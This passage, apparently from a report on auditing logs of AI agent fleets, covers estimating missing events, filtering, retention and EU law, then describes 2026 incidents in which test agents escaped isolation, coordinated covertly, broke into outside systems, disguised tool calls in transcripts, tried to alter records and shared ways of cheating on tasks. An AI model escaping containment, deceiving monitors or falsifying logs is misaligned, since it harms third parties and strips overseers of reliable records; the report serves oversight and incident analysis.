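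To estimate how many requests are in neither log, the auditor can use capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If 95% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 95% of all the fish. Here, the harness's log contains 9,215 of the gateway's 9,700 requests, which is also 95%. If it contains the same share of the requests that the gateway's log lacks, then its 9,400 events are 95% of all requests:

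total = 9,400 ÷ (9,215 ÷ 9,700) = 9,400 × 9,700 ÷ 9,215 ≈ 9,895

That is about 10 more than the 9,885 known requests, so about 10 are in neither log. If the assumptions hold, the true figure is roughly between 3 and 16, allowing only for uncertainty due to chance.

The matching has to be correct. If the auditor fails to pair 50 requests that are in both logs, each log appears to be missing 50 more events than it is, and the estimated total rises to about 9,949.

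The logs also have to be statistically independent, meaning that a request missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other. This differs from being an independent record, which only means that the agent and its harness don't control it. Two teams can run their logs separately and still lose the same events. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, explains that some assumption of this kind is necessary to get a total. With two logs, the auditor can count the requests in both, in only the first and in only the second, but has to estimate the number in neither, and no data are left over to test the assumption.

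### When both logs lose the same events

A script that bypasses the harness's tools is probably more likely than an ordinary tool call to bypass the gateway too. Requests missing from one log will then tend to be missing from the other, and the estimate will be too low. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) reports that this problem is common in human rights research, which uses the same method.

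That paper recalculates its total for several degrees of dependence, and the auditor can do the same. The first column below gives the share of the requests missing from the gateway's log that are also missing from the harness's log:

| Share also missing from the harness's log | Requests in neither log | Completeness of the harness's log |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 10 | 95.0% |
| 20% | 46 | 94.7% |
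| 50% | 185 | 93.3% |
| 80% | 740 | 88.5% |

The three known counts are the same in every row, so they can't show which row is right. Separate counts for emails and uploads give a better idea:

| | Harness's log | Gateway's log | In both | Estimated total | Estimated in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 9,100 | 9,300 | 9,095 | 9,305 | 0 |
| Uploads | 300 | 400 | 120 | 1,000 | 420 |
| Sum | 9,400 | 9,700 | 9,215 | 10,305 | 420 |

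The estimate for requests in neither log rises from 10 to 420. Of the 185 requests known to be missing from the gateway's log, 180 are uploads. The first calculation applied the harness log's overall capture rate of 95% to them, but that rate mostly reflects emails. For uploads, the rate is only 30% (120 of 400).

*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) similarly assumes independence only among cases with the same known characteristics. It gives the example of two lists of people, one mostly from region A and the other mostly from region B. Combining the regions would make the estimated total too high, because few people appear on both lists. An auditor who doesn't split the data may therefore overestimate or underestimate the total.

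The figure of 420 is still uncertain. With only 120 matches, chance alone gives a range of about 300 to 540. The two logs may also not lose uploads independently of each other, for example if both tend to lose the largest files. The auditor could split the uploads by size too, but each group would then have fewer matches and a wider range.

A third record, such as the firewall's list of connections, would help more. It would give seven counts instead of three, one for each combination of logs that can contain a request. A statistical model can use these counts to estimate how strongly the losses in each pair of logs are related. It still has to assume that this relationship is the same for requests that are in the third log and requests that aren't. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that the corresponding assumption becomes harder to interpret with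 more than three lists. If the logs depend on each other in a way that nobody can correct for, the total can't be determined.

None of these calculations can detect a type of action that neither log covers. If the agents can also make phone calls through a service that the harness doesn't log and that bypasses the gateway, the estimate will be the same whether they made 5 calls or 5,000. The auditor has to find another record of the calls, such as the phone company's bill, or state that the estimate excludes phone calls.

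### What test events can rule out

On the same day, the operator had a test agent send 300 emails through a second copy of the harness, with its own counter. Events for all 300 arrived. The counts above don't include these emails.

If the log loses each event independently with probability p, the probability that all 300 arrive is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, this is about 5%. At higher loss rates, all 300 would arrive even less often, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on p. At that rate, the log would still lose about 100 of every 10,000 events.

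Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates the bound, a shortcut that *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so the bound for 300 tests rises from 1% to 1.5%.

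| Tests, all successful | 95% upper bound on the loss rate | Losses this allows in 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The operator would need three test events for every real one to show that the fleet loses no more than about one event a day. If even one of the 300 test events is missing, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

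The fleet's tests suggest a loss rate of at most 1%, but the harness's log lacks 5% of the requests in the gateway's log. If the harness lost 5% of all events at random, the chance of all 300 test events arriving would be about one in five million. The test events probably didn't resemble the missing ones. The test agent always used the email tool, while the 485 missing requests were 280 uploads and 205 emails, and scripts may have sent those emails.

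The operator should therefore choose test events that match real ones in type, size and route. A 1 KB test email can't show that a collector accepts 40 KB events. The operator should also run more tests during busy hours, when queues are most likely to overflow. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long, and an operator should ask the same about tests that find no missing events.

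The formula also works only if losses are independent, but they often come in clusters. If the operator sends all 300 emails at noon, they mostly test whether the log worked at noon. If the operator sends them in 30 groups of ten, and each group arrives or disappears together, they count as only 30 tests and the bound is 9.5%. If the operator spreads the 300 emails evenly over the day, they are 4.8 minutes apart. An outage longer than that would affect at least one email, but a two-minute outage would fall between emails 58% of the time.

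When the auditor has to match records by hand, a random sample of real events can be better than artificial ones. The auditor could pick 300 entries from the gateway's log and look for them in the harness's log, where about 15 would be missing. Because the sample is real, it includes uploads and emails from scripts, but it excludes requests that bypassed the gateway.

For rare and serious actions, it is better to check every one. If the fleet's scope also included payments and the bank's statement listed 20 that day, the auditor could look for all 20 in the log. Even 20 perfect tests would leave an upper bound of about 14% on the share of events missing. *Missing data as data* makes a related point about crime reports. If 99% of a city's residents truthfully report no burglaries, that is much better evidence that burglaries are rare than the same report from only 10%.

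### Losses during an outage

Neither log has any entries between 14:10 and 14:16 on 10 March. Both logs are stored on the same system, which failed while the agents kept working. The harness assigns sequence numbers when it writes to disk, so the missing entries leave no gap in the numbering. Capture-recapture doesn't help either, because none of its counts include requests from those six minutes.

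The auditor can still limit how many there were:

lost events ≤ length of the gap × highest possible rate

The length should run from the last entry before the gap to the first entry after it. The time between the alarm and the repair would be too short if the alarm was late. The result depends mostly on the rate:

| Rate | Requests in six minutes |
|---|---|
| The day's average, about 430 an hour | 43 |
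| The busiest hour of the past three months, 1,500 an hour | 150 |
| The most the gateway lets through, 5 a second | 1,800 |

Only the last figure is a hard bound, and it holds only if the gateway kept enforcing its limit while its log was down. That bound doesn't include requests that bypassed the gateway. The other two figures assume that the six minutes were like normal operation.

Requests may not have arrived at the average rate during the outage, because whatever causes an outage can also raise the event rate. A burst of requests may have caused the outage by overloading the storage. If the failure also made tools return errors, the agents may have retried. Thirty agents that each repeat a request every ten seconds would send 1,080 requests in six minutes, or 25 times the average. Someone may also have caused the outage to hide a large number of actions. But if the agents couldn't work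 without the storage, there may have been no requests.

Other records can narrow the range. For instance, if the model provider's usage data showed that the agents made 60 model calls during the gap, 1,800 requests would be unlikely, though not impossible, since one call can lead to several requests.

### Bounds, estimates and indications

The results for 10 March differ in how much confidence they deserve:

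| Evidence | Result | Kind of result | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers and heartbeat | 12 numbered events missing, up to 23:59 | Exact count | The harness skips or reuses numbers |
| Comparison with the gateway's log | At least 485 events missing | Hard lower bound | False entries, or wrong matches |
| Capture-recapture by action type | About 420 more missing | Statistical estimate | Both logs tend to lose the same events |
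| 300 test events | Loss rate of at most 1% | Statistical bound | The tests differ from real events, or losses come in clusters |
| Six-minute outage | At most 1,800 more missing | Hard upper bound | Requests bypassed the gateway, or it didn't enforce its limit |
| Daily total 8% below the usual Tuesday | Something may be missing | Indication | The agents had less work |

The auditor shouldn't add these numbers together, because the 12 numbered events may already be among the 485. The test result doesn't apply to uploads, so it can't reduce the estimate of 420. The auditor can use an indication such as a low daily total to decide where to look, but shouldn't change the estimate because of it.

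We know from the logs that at least 485 events are missing, so the harness's log is at most 95.1% complete (9,400 of 9,885). We can't set a maximum, because any number of requests could have bypassed both logs. Plausibly, another 300 to 540 requests are in neither log, and up to 150 more are missing because of the outage. The total missing would then be between 785 and 1,175, and the harness's log would be about 89% to 92% complete. This isn't a 95% confidence interval, because it combines a statistical range with a guess about the outage.

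### A model completeness statement

A reader can judge a figure for missing events only if the operator states what it covers and what it assumes. Operators can adapt Zhao's worksheet for claims about agents to do this. Before anyone reads the records, the operator writes down the scope, the period, which records will be used, who or what wrote them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The worksheet also has a field for what still cannot be determined.

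The order matters because an operator who has already seen the results can choose a flattering scope. If the operator excluded uploads, the fleet's log would be about 97.8% complete (9,100 of 9,305). That figure is valid for emails outside the six-minute outage, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know about all requests.

For 10 March, the statement could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
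| Scope | All emails and uploads that the thirty agents sent to outside services; phone calls excluded |
| Period | 10 March 2026, 00:00 to 24:00 UTC |
| Time of reading | 12 March 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| Records and writers | Harness's log, written by the harness under the agent team; gateway's log, written by the gateway under the network team; both on the same storage system |
| Events in the harness's log | 9,400 |
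| Known gaps | 485 requests that only the gateway logged (280 uploads, 205 emails); 12 missing sequence numbers, possibly among the 485; no entries in either log from 14:10 to 14:16; no heartbeat after 23:59 |
| Bound | At least 485 events missing, so at most 95.1% complete; no upper limit on the number missing |
| Estimate | 785 to 1,175 events missing, so about 89% to 92% complete |
| Assumptions | No false entries; correct matching; independent losses within emails and within uploads; no more than 1,500 requests an hour during the outage |
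| Out of reach | Any type of request that neither log covers |
| Next steps | Record uploads made by scripts; move the gateway's log to separate storage; include uploads in the test events |

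## What may be filtered out, and how long must the rest be kept?

An operator can leave events out of an audit log without misleading anyone, as long as it records what it left out. For example, the firm's document agent lists the contents of its folder in every run, and an investigator will rarely need that event. Leaving it out saves money, and leaving out other data protects people's privacy.

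### Where to filter

| Place | Advantages | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Dropped events use no network or storage, and secrets never leave the machine | An agent that controls its harness can change the filter; nobody can recover a dropped event |
| Collector | One set of rules covers all sources, and a separate team can control it | Secrets have already reached the collector; one mistake affects every source |
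| Central store | The operator can keep everything for a few days and undo a mistake | The operator pays to transport everything, and more people may see the unfiltered data |

It therefore seems best to remove credentials at the source and drop routine event types at the collector. The source should number events before it filters them, so that a dropped event leaves a gap in the numbering.

Filter rules should list the event types to drop, not those to keep, because a list of types to keep will silently exclude any new type that a harness update adds. The rules also have to be narrow. If a harness uses the tool name "files" for both listing and deleting, a rule that drops all "files" events will also remove the records of deletions.

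### Sampling

With sampling, an operator keeps only a share of the runs. The operator can choose which runs to keep when they start (head sampling) or after they end (tail sampling).

Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 runs a day, and 20 of them include an external email that nobody approved. If the operator keeps a random 1% of runs, chosen at the start, the chance of keeping at least one of the 20 is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). With tail sampling, the operator could keep every run that included an external email, and therefore all 20, plus 1% of the others.

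With tail sampling, the collector has to hold all of a run's events until the run ends. If an agent works for three days, the collector holds its first events for three days, and a crash in that time can destroy them. Tail sampling also keeps only what the operator already considers important. A run that opened a document in March may be discarded as routine, and its record would then be missing in June if the document appears in a newspaper.

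Sampling can also ruin a comparison between two logs. If the harness and the mail gateway each independently keep a random 1% of runs, only about one run in 10,000 will be in both, and nearly every email will appear to be missing from one log. To keep the same runs from both sources, the collector can hash each run's trace identifier and keep the runs whose hashes fall in the lowest 1% of the possible range. The hash should use a secret key, because otherwise the harness could choose identifiers that the collector would drop.

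A random sample of runs can be used to estimate totals. If 3 of 100 runs sampled from 10,000 opened a confidential file, about 300 of the 10,000 probably did, although sampling error alone means the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 850. But the sample can't show whether a particular run outside it opened one. An audit log should therefore keep every action that has an effect outside the agent.

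### Telling a drop from a loss

When an auditor finds a gap, they need to know whether a filter caused it. If the filter counts what it drops, they can calculate:

lost events = events numbered by the source − events in the store − events dropped on purpose

Suppose the document agent's harness assigns sequence numbers to 960 events in a day, eight for each of 120 runs. The collector drops the 120 folder listings and records how many it dropped. The store holds 835 events, so 960 − 835 − 120 = 5 events are lost. Without the collector's count, the auditor would see 125 gaps and couldn't tell whether any were losses. The collector should also save the sequence numbers of the events it drops, so that the auditor can identify the five lost events. This takes about 1 KB a day here.

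The operator should give each set of filter rules a version number and record when it took effect and who approved it. An auditor who finds no folder listings for 10 March can then look up the rules that applied that day. A new rule that removes one event in eight will set off an alarm for falling volume, and whoever responds should be able to see from these records that the rules changed that morning.

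Someone could also use a filter to hide an action, for instance by adding a rule that drops records of emails to one address. A second person should therefore approve each change to the rules. The operator can keep a random 1% of dropped events for a week and check that they match the rules, which would also catch many mistakes.

Deletion under a retention schedule needs a record too. A deletion marker could record that on 12 September the store deleted the harness's events 1 to 960 from 10 March under retention rule 4. If a gap has no marker, the events were either lost or deleted without permission. A marker can also be suspicious, for example if it cites a six-month rule for events that were only 40 days old when they were deleted.

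In the hash chain described earlier, an auditor needs each event to recalculate its hash, so even an authorized deletion makes part of the chain impossible to check. The writer can avoid this by computing the hash in two steps, with a random value r_i for each event:

e_i = H(event_i, r_i)

h_i = H(e_i, h_(i−1))

The store later deletes the event and r_i but keeps e_i, which is enough to check the rest of the chain. If the hash did not include the random value, someone could recover a short event by guessing. For example, if the firm has 500 clients, they could try each one as the recipient until the hash matched.

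### Storage

Consider a fleet of 1,000 agents, each producing 2,000 events of 5 KB a day:

1,000 × 2,000 × 5 KB = 10 GB a day, or about 1.8 TB in six months

If the operator also stores the full prompt of every model call, with 500 calls per agent and 200 KB per prompt, this adds:

1,000 × 500 × 200 KB = 100 GB a day, or about 18 TB in six months

Dropping a tenth of the events would save only 1 GB a day. Prompts offer much larger savings because they repeat earlier text. The harness sends the model the whole message list at every call, so the fiftieth prompt of a run usually contains nearly everything in the first forty-nine.

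The operator can store each message once, under its hash, and record each prompt as a list of hashes. Suppose a run has 50 calls, the first prompt is 4 KB, and each later prompt is 8 KB longer than the last. The 50 prompts then average 200 KB and total 10 MB. The distinct messages take only 396 KB, and the lists of hashes add about 41 KB at 32 bytes per hash. If each agent does ten such runs a day, the fleet's prompts need about 4.4 GB a day instead of 100 GB.

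| What the operator stores | Six months of storage |
|---|---|
| Events only | 1.8 TB |
| Events and full prompts | 20 TB |
| Events and prompts, with each message stored once | 2.6 TB |

Real savings may be smaller. In tests by Dai and colleagues, storing each piece of content once shrank the outside log by only about 60%, though their runs were short. When the log stores each message only once, losing a message damages every prompt that contained it, and the operator can delete a message only when no remaining prompt uses it. If customers share one pool of messages, a matching hash may reveal that two of them sent the same document, so each customer should have a separate pool.

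Older logs can move to cheaper, slower storage. If that storage costs a tenth as much and the operator moves everything after 30 days, the cost for six months falls to about a quarter:

(30 + 153 × 0.1) ÷ 183 ≈ 25%

Retrieving old data from the archive may take hours. A small index in fast storage, listing each event's time, agent, action and correlation identifier, lets an investigator identify what to retrieve. At 200 bytes per event, the index for six months is about 73 GB. The operator should also regularly retrieve a random sample of old events, because otherwise nobody would notice a damaged archive until an investigation needed it.

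### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk AI systems in three places:

| Provision | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers, who must build the system this way | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Providers | Keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months |
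| Article 26(6) | Deployers | Keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months |

A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both.

Six months is only the minimum. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and the appliedAI Institute describes the same rule for deployers. If rejected job applicants could sue for a year, for example, six months would be hard to justify. Other laws, especially data protection law, can also change the period. Providers that are financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

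Most agents probably won't fall under these rules. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count, while one that summarises documents for a law firm probably wouldn't. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

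The duties don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

None of the three provisions defines a test for completeness. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German engineering association, explains that the events recorded under Article 12 must help detect risks and major changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match,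 and the people who verified the result.

The retention duties cover logs that a system has generated. If a source fails silently, its events never enter the log, so an operator could keep every log it has for six months without anyone noticing the gap.

### The unfinished standards

Two technical standards are meant to explain how to comply, but neither appears to be final. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still listed it as a final draft in September. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, went out to national standards bodies for comment in May. If the EU formally recognises the finished version, companies that follow it can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

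The headings in the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), cover choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice, storage, retention, protection and privacy, but none mentions checking whether events are missing. VDE's summary of the 2025 draft of the international standard doesn't mention such a check either. According to that summary, operators should keep logs for a long time only if regulation or another legal purpose requires it.

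### The case for keeping less

A log of agents' actions can be more sensitive than the systems it describes, because it collects data from all of them in one place. If the firm stores full prompts, its log contains the text of every document the agent has opened. Someone who breaks into the log can read files from many clients' matters without access to any of the original folders. If the firm keeps prompts for six months instead of 30 days, a single leak also exposes about six times as much.

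Prompts can contain passwords and access keys, and automatic filters don't find all of them. If a fleet's prompts include 200 credentials a day and a filter removes 99%, two a day stay in the log, or about 366 after six months. Using credentials that expire within an hour reduces the harm, since most of those in a stolen log would no longer work.

Personal data raises a further problem, because the people described in a document may not know that an agent has read it. Some customers' contracts also forbid the operator to keep their prompts, so the operator cannot keep a complete log without breaking those contracts.

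The main argument for keeping more is that people can discover an incident months after it happened. In March 2026, Microsoft told customers about a gap in Defender for Cloud Apps' sign-in events that had begun in February 2025. A customer with six months of Entra logs could check only the period since mid-September and had already lost the records for the first seven months of the gap.

An operator could base its retention period on how long it took to discover past incidents, but this leaves out the incidents that nobody discovered, some of which may have stayed hidden because the log was already gone. Even if the operator discovered nine out of ten known incidents within 90 days, keeping logs for 90 days may not be long enough.

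A single retention period for the whole log is therefore a poor compromise. An investigator can establish that an email went to the wrong person from an event of 5 KB, and needs the 200 KB prompt mainly to find out why. An operator could set periods like these, which are suggestions and not legal advice:

| Part of the log | Period |
|---|---|
| Events, with the user, arguments, result and approval | At least a year, or as long as someone could bring a claim |
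| Prompts and tool results | 90 days |
| Reasoning text | 30 days |
| Passwords and access keys | Never store them |
| Filter rules, drop counts and deletion markers | Longer than the events they explain |

If prompts are part of a high-risk system's automatically generated log, the six-month minimum probably applies to them too. The operator must be able to stop deletion at once when a dispute begins. Otherwise, scheduled deletion could remove the relevant prompts while lawyers are still deciding what to request.

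Encryption makes it easier to keep prompts and events for different periods. If the operator encrypts each run's prompts with a separate key, deleting that key makes them unreadable everywhere, including in backups. The events remain readable, so an investigator can still see what the agent did.

### What model providers keep

An operator that deletes its prompts may not be able to recover them from the model's provider, because many business customers have zero data retention. Under this arrangement, the provider doesn't keep the customer's prompts or the model's outputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed these arrangements in 2026.

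In February, Anthropic set a public goal of writing an internal report on how different retention policies could help it prevent misuse. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that it finished the report on 29 March, three days before the target date. Anthropic had also promised to publish a follow-up goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May, it chose not to set one, explaining that it had begun a major project on retention for certain future models and that its internal processes would keep the work moving without a public deadline. Outsiders therefore had no new date by which to judge its later work on retention.

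Five weeks later, Anthropic introduced a stricter policy that, from 9 June, required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, even for customers with zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. By default, no employee can read the data. When an approved reviewer does, for instance because an automated system has flagged a conversation, Anthropic records the access in what it calls a "tamper-proof log", although by Zhao's standard an auditor could not confirm that the log is tamper-proof.

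Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that many customers in regulated industries objected to the retention requirement, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. In August, OpenAI began testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions while keeping zero retention. The system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

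Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the data and send any warnings to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storage and access. For the fleet above, 30 days of full prompts would be about 3 TB.

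The 30-day rule is still Anthropic's default, despite Willing's headline. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) still applied it to six models, three Fable and three Mythos. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications until the new system is ready for them.

| Arrangement for Anthropic's most capable models | Who holds the prompts and outputs | What an auditor could normally get after two months |
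|---|---|---|
| Default | Anthropic or the cloud platform, for at least 30 days | Nothing |
| Temporary zero retention | Neither of them | Nothing |
| Customer's own storage | The customer, under its own retention policy | Whatever the customer has kept |

Other Claude models are still covered by each customer's existing agreement and settings. Anthropic designed these rules to detect misuse, not to give customers an audit log, and the retained data doesn't show whether a tool call took effect. An operator that must keep logs for six months therefore has to keep its own.

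Storing the data with the customer also removes an independent record, because copies in the operator's own cloud account prove little if the operator can change them.

The provider could instead keep only a hash of each call, computed with a random value that the customer stores alongside the prompt. The hashes for the fleet's 500,000 daily calls would take about 16 MB. An auditor could check the customer's copies against the hashes and count the missing calls. Whether customers would accept this under zero retention depends on their contracts. Willing advises them to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts and responses.

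## What do AI companies and their customers record today?

AI companies run agents themselves, often thousands at a time, to train and test their models. In 2026, several companies found that some of these agents had done things nobody intended. The investigations that followed are the best public evidence of how well audit logs work when someone needs to find out what an agent did.

### The records of the July incident

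In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security holes. Some of the agents escaped their isolated environment, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, a team from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own findings. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through a server meant to supply software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

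OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. To reconstruct what they did together, the investigators had to combine several records:

| Record | What it contributed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts of agent runs | Each agent's reasoning and tool calls | No times for individual actions; most transcripts lack small pieces |
| A copy of the package server's storage | More than 70,000 messages and files that agents left for each other | OpenAI made the copy after agents had gained administrator access |
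| The log of OpenAI's web cache, through which some agents could fetch web pages | Requests to outside sites in May | Only requests that went through the cache |
| Security alerts | The first signs of trouble, with exact times | Only what the monitoring tool looked for |
| Hugging Face's own logs | About 17,600 actions by the attackers | Nothing about the agents' reasoning, or what they did elsewhere |

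OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing records. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attackers had reached its data. On 20 July, while following up one of its own alerts, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also come across OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its own investigation. The credentials and the account name served as correlation identifiers, although nobody had planned to use them that way.

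OpenAI's timeline starts on 20 April, almost twelve weeks before the break-in, with a file that agents wrote to the package server. OpenAI rightly calls this only the earliest confirmed write, because a log can't rule out an earlier one that left no trace. When the server failed in early July, responders saved its storage before building a new server. The rebuild wiped the agents' messages from the working server, so without the saved copy, those from May and June would probably no longer exist.

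### How complete the records were

Wijk and colleagues checked their transcripts against a second record, much as one can check a harness's log against a gateway's. They drew a random sample of 100 messages that agents had left on the package server between 7 and 13 July, and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. But most transcripts are missing some of the agent's actions, so together they contain only a bit over 90% of that activity.

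A sample of 100 gives only an approximate figure. If they found 92 of the messages, for example, the true share could plausibly be from about 85% to 96%.

The 90% figure also covers only the main message board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages on the package server. If both figures are right, the investigators could read and trace about 86% of those messages (0.95 × 0.9). Agents also exchanged files through outside services. The investigators believe these exchanges made up a small share, but they had no full record of them.

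Some gaps in the transcripts came from resets of the containers the agents ran in. An unknown number of transcripts also stop early. The transcripts show when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI told the investigators that it didn't have enough time and computing power to reconstruct when each action happened. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved, so at least some of the times existed outside the transcripts. Adding the time to each event when the harness wrote it would have taken far less work than reconstructing the times later.

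Outside investigators also see only what the company's search finds. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI searched for every run from that week that mentioned the main message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The team then significantly expanded and revised its report. The logs already contained the extra transcripts, but the first search had missed them. Even the second search would miss an agent that never used the main board.

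A complete transcript can still be wrong. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts contain tool calls that an agent disguised, so that the transcript shows a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the log correctly recorded the command an agent appeared to run while the machine ran another. A separate record of programs started on the machine could expose the difference.

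Agents also tried to delete or edit messages, and many wanted to change their transcripts afterwards. The investigators found no successful attempt but can't rule one out. By the time OpenAI copied the server's storage on 20 July, agents had held administrator access to it. On 19 July, agents had also read credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If an outside party had held checkpoints of the messages and transcripts from before the agents gained this access, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed the earlier entries.

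Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so the team used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One initially missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues write that they can't rule out that it misled them.

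### Warnings that people saw

Missing records seem to have done less harm in July than records that people saw and didn't act on in time. OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in and another after it:

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't learn how significant this was |
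| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the test and its message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the package server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | They took the server offline, blocked the known weakness and built a new server; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

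The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's systems. The responders needed a rule for what to do when agents communicate without permission. A more complete log would not have helped them much, because they already knew about the message board. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

The harness also recorded a lot of reasoning about the attack in the transcripts, but no person or program was reading it at the time. OpenAI had software that checks reasoning text for misbehaviour, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it didn't run on these tests.

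OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI drew on its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors it used in its review. If the deployed monitoring includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

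In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet and sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot. ynet's *OpenAI איבדה שליטה על סוכני ה-AI שלה*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a person acknowledged the monitoring alert within three minutes. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand more than two hours later. An operator who tests whether an alarm reaches someone should also test whether that person can stop the agent.

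### Older logs and new cases

After July, OpenAI began searching its older logs for similar behaviour. One person briefed on the matter put the number of incidents at roughly two dozen by mid-September, Reuters reported on 25 September in The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. The number was still rising, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. It had notified dozens of outside organisations by then, and more than 100 a week later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

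In one case, OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme:

- **June:** the agents enter the portal without permission.
- **August:** OpenAI discovers the activity.
- **10 September:** OpenAI reports it in an email to a general government inbox.
- **23 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public. He says he has told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this way of reporting it was unacceptable.

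OpenAI probably had the relevant records from June onwards, since its review relies mainly on internal logs. The company took at least a month to find the activity, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government. Better logging could have shortened only the first delay, and only if someone had been searching the logs.

The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had accessed patient records. The strength of this evidence depends on whether OpenAI's records would have shown such access. The portal's own log would be a useful second source.

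OpenAI also knew about some agent behaviour that it did not treat as an incident. In September, outside investigators discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a mostly abandoned German wiki and used it to share ways of cheating on tasks. SiliconANGLE quotes OpenAI as saying it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer wants) "largely as a research question". It had therefore classified the wiki activity as research rather than security, so an auditor who asked only for OpenAI's security incidents would not have found it.

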